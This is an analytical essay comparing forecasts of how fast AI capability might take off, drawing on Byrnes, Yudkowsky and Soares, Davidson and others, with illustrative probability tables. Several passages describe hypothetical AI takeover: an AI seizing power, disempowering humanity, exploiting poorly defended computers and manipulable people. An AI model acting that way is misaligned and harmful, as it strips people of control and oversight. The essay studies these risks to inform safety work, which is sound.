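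The game of Go gives some support to each of them. Between the 15th and 40th hours of its training, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warned that progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Needing that much more is a serious obstacle if the skilled player already requires a data center, but if Byrnes is right that one gaming chip is enough, a company could quickly buy 300 of them.

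Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a small team taking an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. He said he would probably go a little higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find it more likely. He gave higher odds to less extreme cases, with about 10% for a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% for one at any time before AI is vastly superhuman.

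Byrnes's trigger has not been met, but progress in language models has challenged some of his other beliefs. In an early 2026 interview on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", because a system can keep improving in some ways while remaining limited in others, as chess programs do. He said he had never had a strong opinion about how far they would get, but supposed he would have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still thought they struggled more the further a task was from their training data. He attributed their success at olympiad mathematics to the tens of thousands of published problems and the limited number of techniques for solving them.

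More fundamentally, Byrnes claims that language models can't keep building on new knowledge without help. In the interview he imagined sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years, with no new training data, and predicted that they would not invent science as humans did. Nobody can run that test, and AI could transform the economy without passing it. His example of a company that grows to $1 billion a year without human help is a much more useful test, because people would notice if it happened.

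### A threshold of generality

Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans suggests that AI could cross a threshold just by becoming somewhat better, without a new kind of algorithm. He and Nate Soares returned to this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of its online supplement titled *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer "Probably."

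Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. AI might likewise need only a model three or four times larger than today's, or it might need a new architecture and a decade of research. The missing piece could be long-term memory, continuous learning, the ability to build smarter AI, or something nobody has considered. They say they don't know where the thresholds are, so they can't judge how close a present system is to one.

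If the threshold could be anywhere, AI might earn any amount before reaching it. But this version loses some support as AI improves, because each advance without a jump rules out one place where the threshold might have been. According to the supplement, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is five or six increases of three or four times each, and none set off a takeoff. For illustration, someone who had given each increase a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold would have given AI only a 53% to 59% chance of getting this far without a jump.

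Parameters are only loosely comparable to brain size, and something other than size may have been decisive in human evolution. But a related prediction of Yudkowsky's has also done badly. In *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), her review of the book, Clara Collier recalls his prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and says it has already spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky could reply that present systems are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so they were never at the general level of any person. He anticipated this reply in 2013, when he said that if near-human AI lasted for decades, it would probably resemble chess programs. The reply is less convincing for models that write software, hold conversations and prove theorems using largely the same methods.

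Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case for danger doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. If AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world, it will eventually surpass people, and they expect that to be fatal however fast it happens. They consider rapid self-improvement "decently likely", but they treat thresholds mainly as a reason to act early. Max Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that in their book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control.

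Collier disagrees, arguing that if AI improves continuously, researchers can learn from weaker systems and get more than one attempt at making it safe, so disaster is nearly certain only if there is some radical discontinuity. Yet the book's introduction has only two sentences on fast takeoff. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid, where engineers may have a lot of relevant experience and still get only one attempt.

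William MacAskill, a philosopher who also reviewed the book, thought its case depended on a sudden jump too. He defended his review in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Supporters of the book had said that present safety research is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of this when researchers might later have more time and help from nearly human-level AI.

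Harms's asteroid analogy shows that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, but it leaves MacAskill's question about confidence unanswered. AI's sales can count against the claim that a jump is likely, but not against the separate claim that superintelligence would be fatal at any speed, since that claim doesn't depend on how takeoff happens.

### AI that does AI research

Good's 1965 argument already used this trigger. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned it into a quantitative model in 2023. His *Takeoff speeds report* weights the cognitive tasks people do for pay by how much they earn from each. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily do 20% of this work until it could readily do all of it. "Readily" means firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, so the report measures AI's ability rather than its actual use.

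Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The time this takes depends on how fast effective compute grows:

years = log(10,000) / log(yearly growth factor)

Takeoff lasts 5.7 years if growth is fivefold a year, and two years if it is a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth would probably exceed fivefold and could reach a hundredfold, because investors would spend more and AI would do part of the research. He expected that once AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, it would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8, and that this factor would rise. In his simulations, this kind of automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

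Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff lasting under a year and 50% to one lasting under three years. Even if progress was continuous, he gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff lasting under a year and about 60% to one lasting under five years. He stressed that these figures were not robust.

A takeoff can therefore be very fast without any discontinuity. As Alexander points out in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the face of Mount Everest is continuous, with every point close in height to its neighbors, but nobody would want to ski down it. Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments may also support this kind of takeoff, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of them do. Suppose training an AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. A company that roughly triples the size of its training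 runs each year would go from one to the other in about a year. Each model would be only a little better than the last, but the economy would have no time for a four-year doubling.

Davidson expected AI to be very useful before takeoff ended. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while its economic effect was still below $3 trillion a year. An effect of $3 trillion corresponds to about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to manage more than 60%, and probably more than 85%, before it could take over. Today's AI industry is much smaller than $3 trillion a year, so events so far could have ruled out at most that 15%, and they give little reason to revise his forecast.

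World output could still lag far behind what AI is able to do. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited machine thinking would raise output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of factories and equipment stayed the same. If people kept control of AI, he expected it to take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, even though it might gain the ability to do them in about three. He also described an extreme case in which regulations prevent AI from having much economic effect until it suddenly seizes power.

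An even faster loop might run through software alone. Forethought, the research organization where MacAskill works, has studied this possibility, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research on algorithms, better software provides more or better researchers on the same chips. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total past research doubles. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, then

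time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^((1 − r)/r)

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes three months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 13 months when *r* is 1.5, two and a half years when it is 1, and almost nine years when it is 0.75. The formula leaves out shortages of chips for experiments, and *r* would probably fall as researchers used up the easier ideas. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would bring three to five years' worth of progress, at current rates, in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at about 10–20%.

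AI's skill at programming doesn't by itself show that this trigger is being met. The host of the *Doom Debates* interview, a longtime software engineer, said in early 2026 that he hardly looked at his own code anymore, because telling an AI agent what to change was faster. But AI research also involves choosing ideas, designing experiments and judging the results. Byrnes expects language models to help with this only in the way that search engines, software libraries and other earlier research tools did. Greenblatt is more optimistic about their abilities. Assuming AGI arrives before 2035, he gave about a 65% chance that language models would be the main route to fully automated AI research.

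### When "not yet" costs a theory nothing

If a theory predicts a jump only after some trigger, the absence of a jump before then doesn't count against it, provided that its proponents named the trigger in advance, that people can recognize the trigger without waiting for the jump, and that none of the proponents' other expectations for the period has proved wrong. If people can recognize the trigger only by the jump itself, the theory is true by definition, since any AI that didn't take off must have fallen short of the trigger. Useful AI also counts against the view of anyone who expected weak AI to be useless, even if the trigger was never met.

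| Trigger | Named beforehand? | Recognizable before the jump? | Have related beliefs failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of algorithm | Yes, Byrnes was writing about brain-like AGI by April 2022, before ChatGPT | Partly, but perhaps only shortly before | Language models have done more than he would have guessed |
| A threshold of generality | Yes, but without a location | No | AI has spent longer near human level than Yudkowsky expected |
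| AI that does AI research | Yes, since 1965 | Mostly, though nobody has agreed on how much research AI must do | Few, so far |

The passage of time can also count against a theory if its proponents gave a date. In 2025 Byrnes said superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away, so its absence in 2026 is hardly any evidence against his view.

Greenblatt estimated that the record overall favors gradualism over the kind of sudden, small-team takeoff that Byrnes defends, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. He thought the sudden-takeoff view made almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI, whereas gradualism predicted the massive investment that followed. He added that this ratio would make little difference to someone who was already very confident. He also said that Yudkowsky had predicted no earlier economic effects, which is a fair description of Yudkowsky's view on world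 output but too strong for revenue.

The next table shows how the loss is divided among the versions, which a single ratio doesn't show. It uses illustrative figures for an imaginary person who starts with a 40% probability for the gradualist view and 20% for each version of a fast takeoff. The person gave the new-algorithm version an 80% chance of useful AI without a jump, because language models might have stalled before earning much. They thought the threshold was equally likely to be at any of ten steps of ability, and AI has now taken six, which leaves a 40% chance that the threshold is still ahead. They also allowed a 5% chance that AI would have taken over AI research, and started a takeoff, before it earned as much as it does now.

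| View | Probability before | Chance it gave to useful AI without a jump so far | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | 40% | 100% | 48% |
| New algorithm | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| Threshold of generality | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| AI research by AI | 20% | 95% | 23% |

The person's total probability for a fast takeoff falls from 60% to 52%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favor of gradualism. The threshold version loses half its probability, while the version in which AI research causes the takeoff gains a little because competing hypotheses lost more.

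The evidence so far has weakened the AI-research version least, and this version will face the clearest test. If AI takes over nearly all AI research, someone who holds this version might give an 80% chance that the following year brings at least three years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, while a gradualist might give 40%. Seeing that acceleration would favor the AI-research version by 2 to 1, and not seeing it would favor the gradualist view by 3 to 1 (60% against 20%). The test requires both sides to agree beforehand on what counts as taking over the research.

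### A later jump in a changed world

Even if a jump comes later, useful AI may already have changed the world in which it happens. Christiano told Byrnes in 2023 that if other AI transformed the world before AGI, he would care much less about AGI as a separate category. He thought a fast takeoff would already be considerably less feasible by the time AI was earning $10 trillion a year. He also thought people would probably be much better prepared for AI by then, which was a large part of what mattered to him about a slow takeoff.

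Byrnes doubted that such changes would affect the work of making AGI safe, which he thought would be much the same even in a world without the internet. In *Foom & Doom 1* he also considered Christiano's suggestion that well-behaved AI could use up the "free energy" that a dangerous AI might exploit to gain power, such as poorly defended computers, profitable opportunities nobody has taken, and people open to manipulation. Byrnes replied that a more capable AI would find more of it, so a mediocre AI could spend years taking every opportunity it could find and still leave a huge number for a superintelligence. He thought a few intermediate stages wouldn't help, because at least one step between them would still be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

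Some preparations would help against either kind of AI. Better-defended computers are harder for any AI to seize, and governments with experience of AI may respond faster. Whether other preparations help depends on what the dangerous AI is like. Monitoring large data centers would do little to stop a project that needs only a few chips, and safety methods designed for language models might not work on an AI that learns in a different way. The AI boom could also make a later jump more dangerous. Byrnes expects that by the time a brain-like AGI arrives, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of it at human speed.
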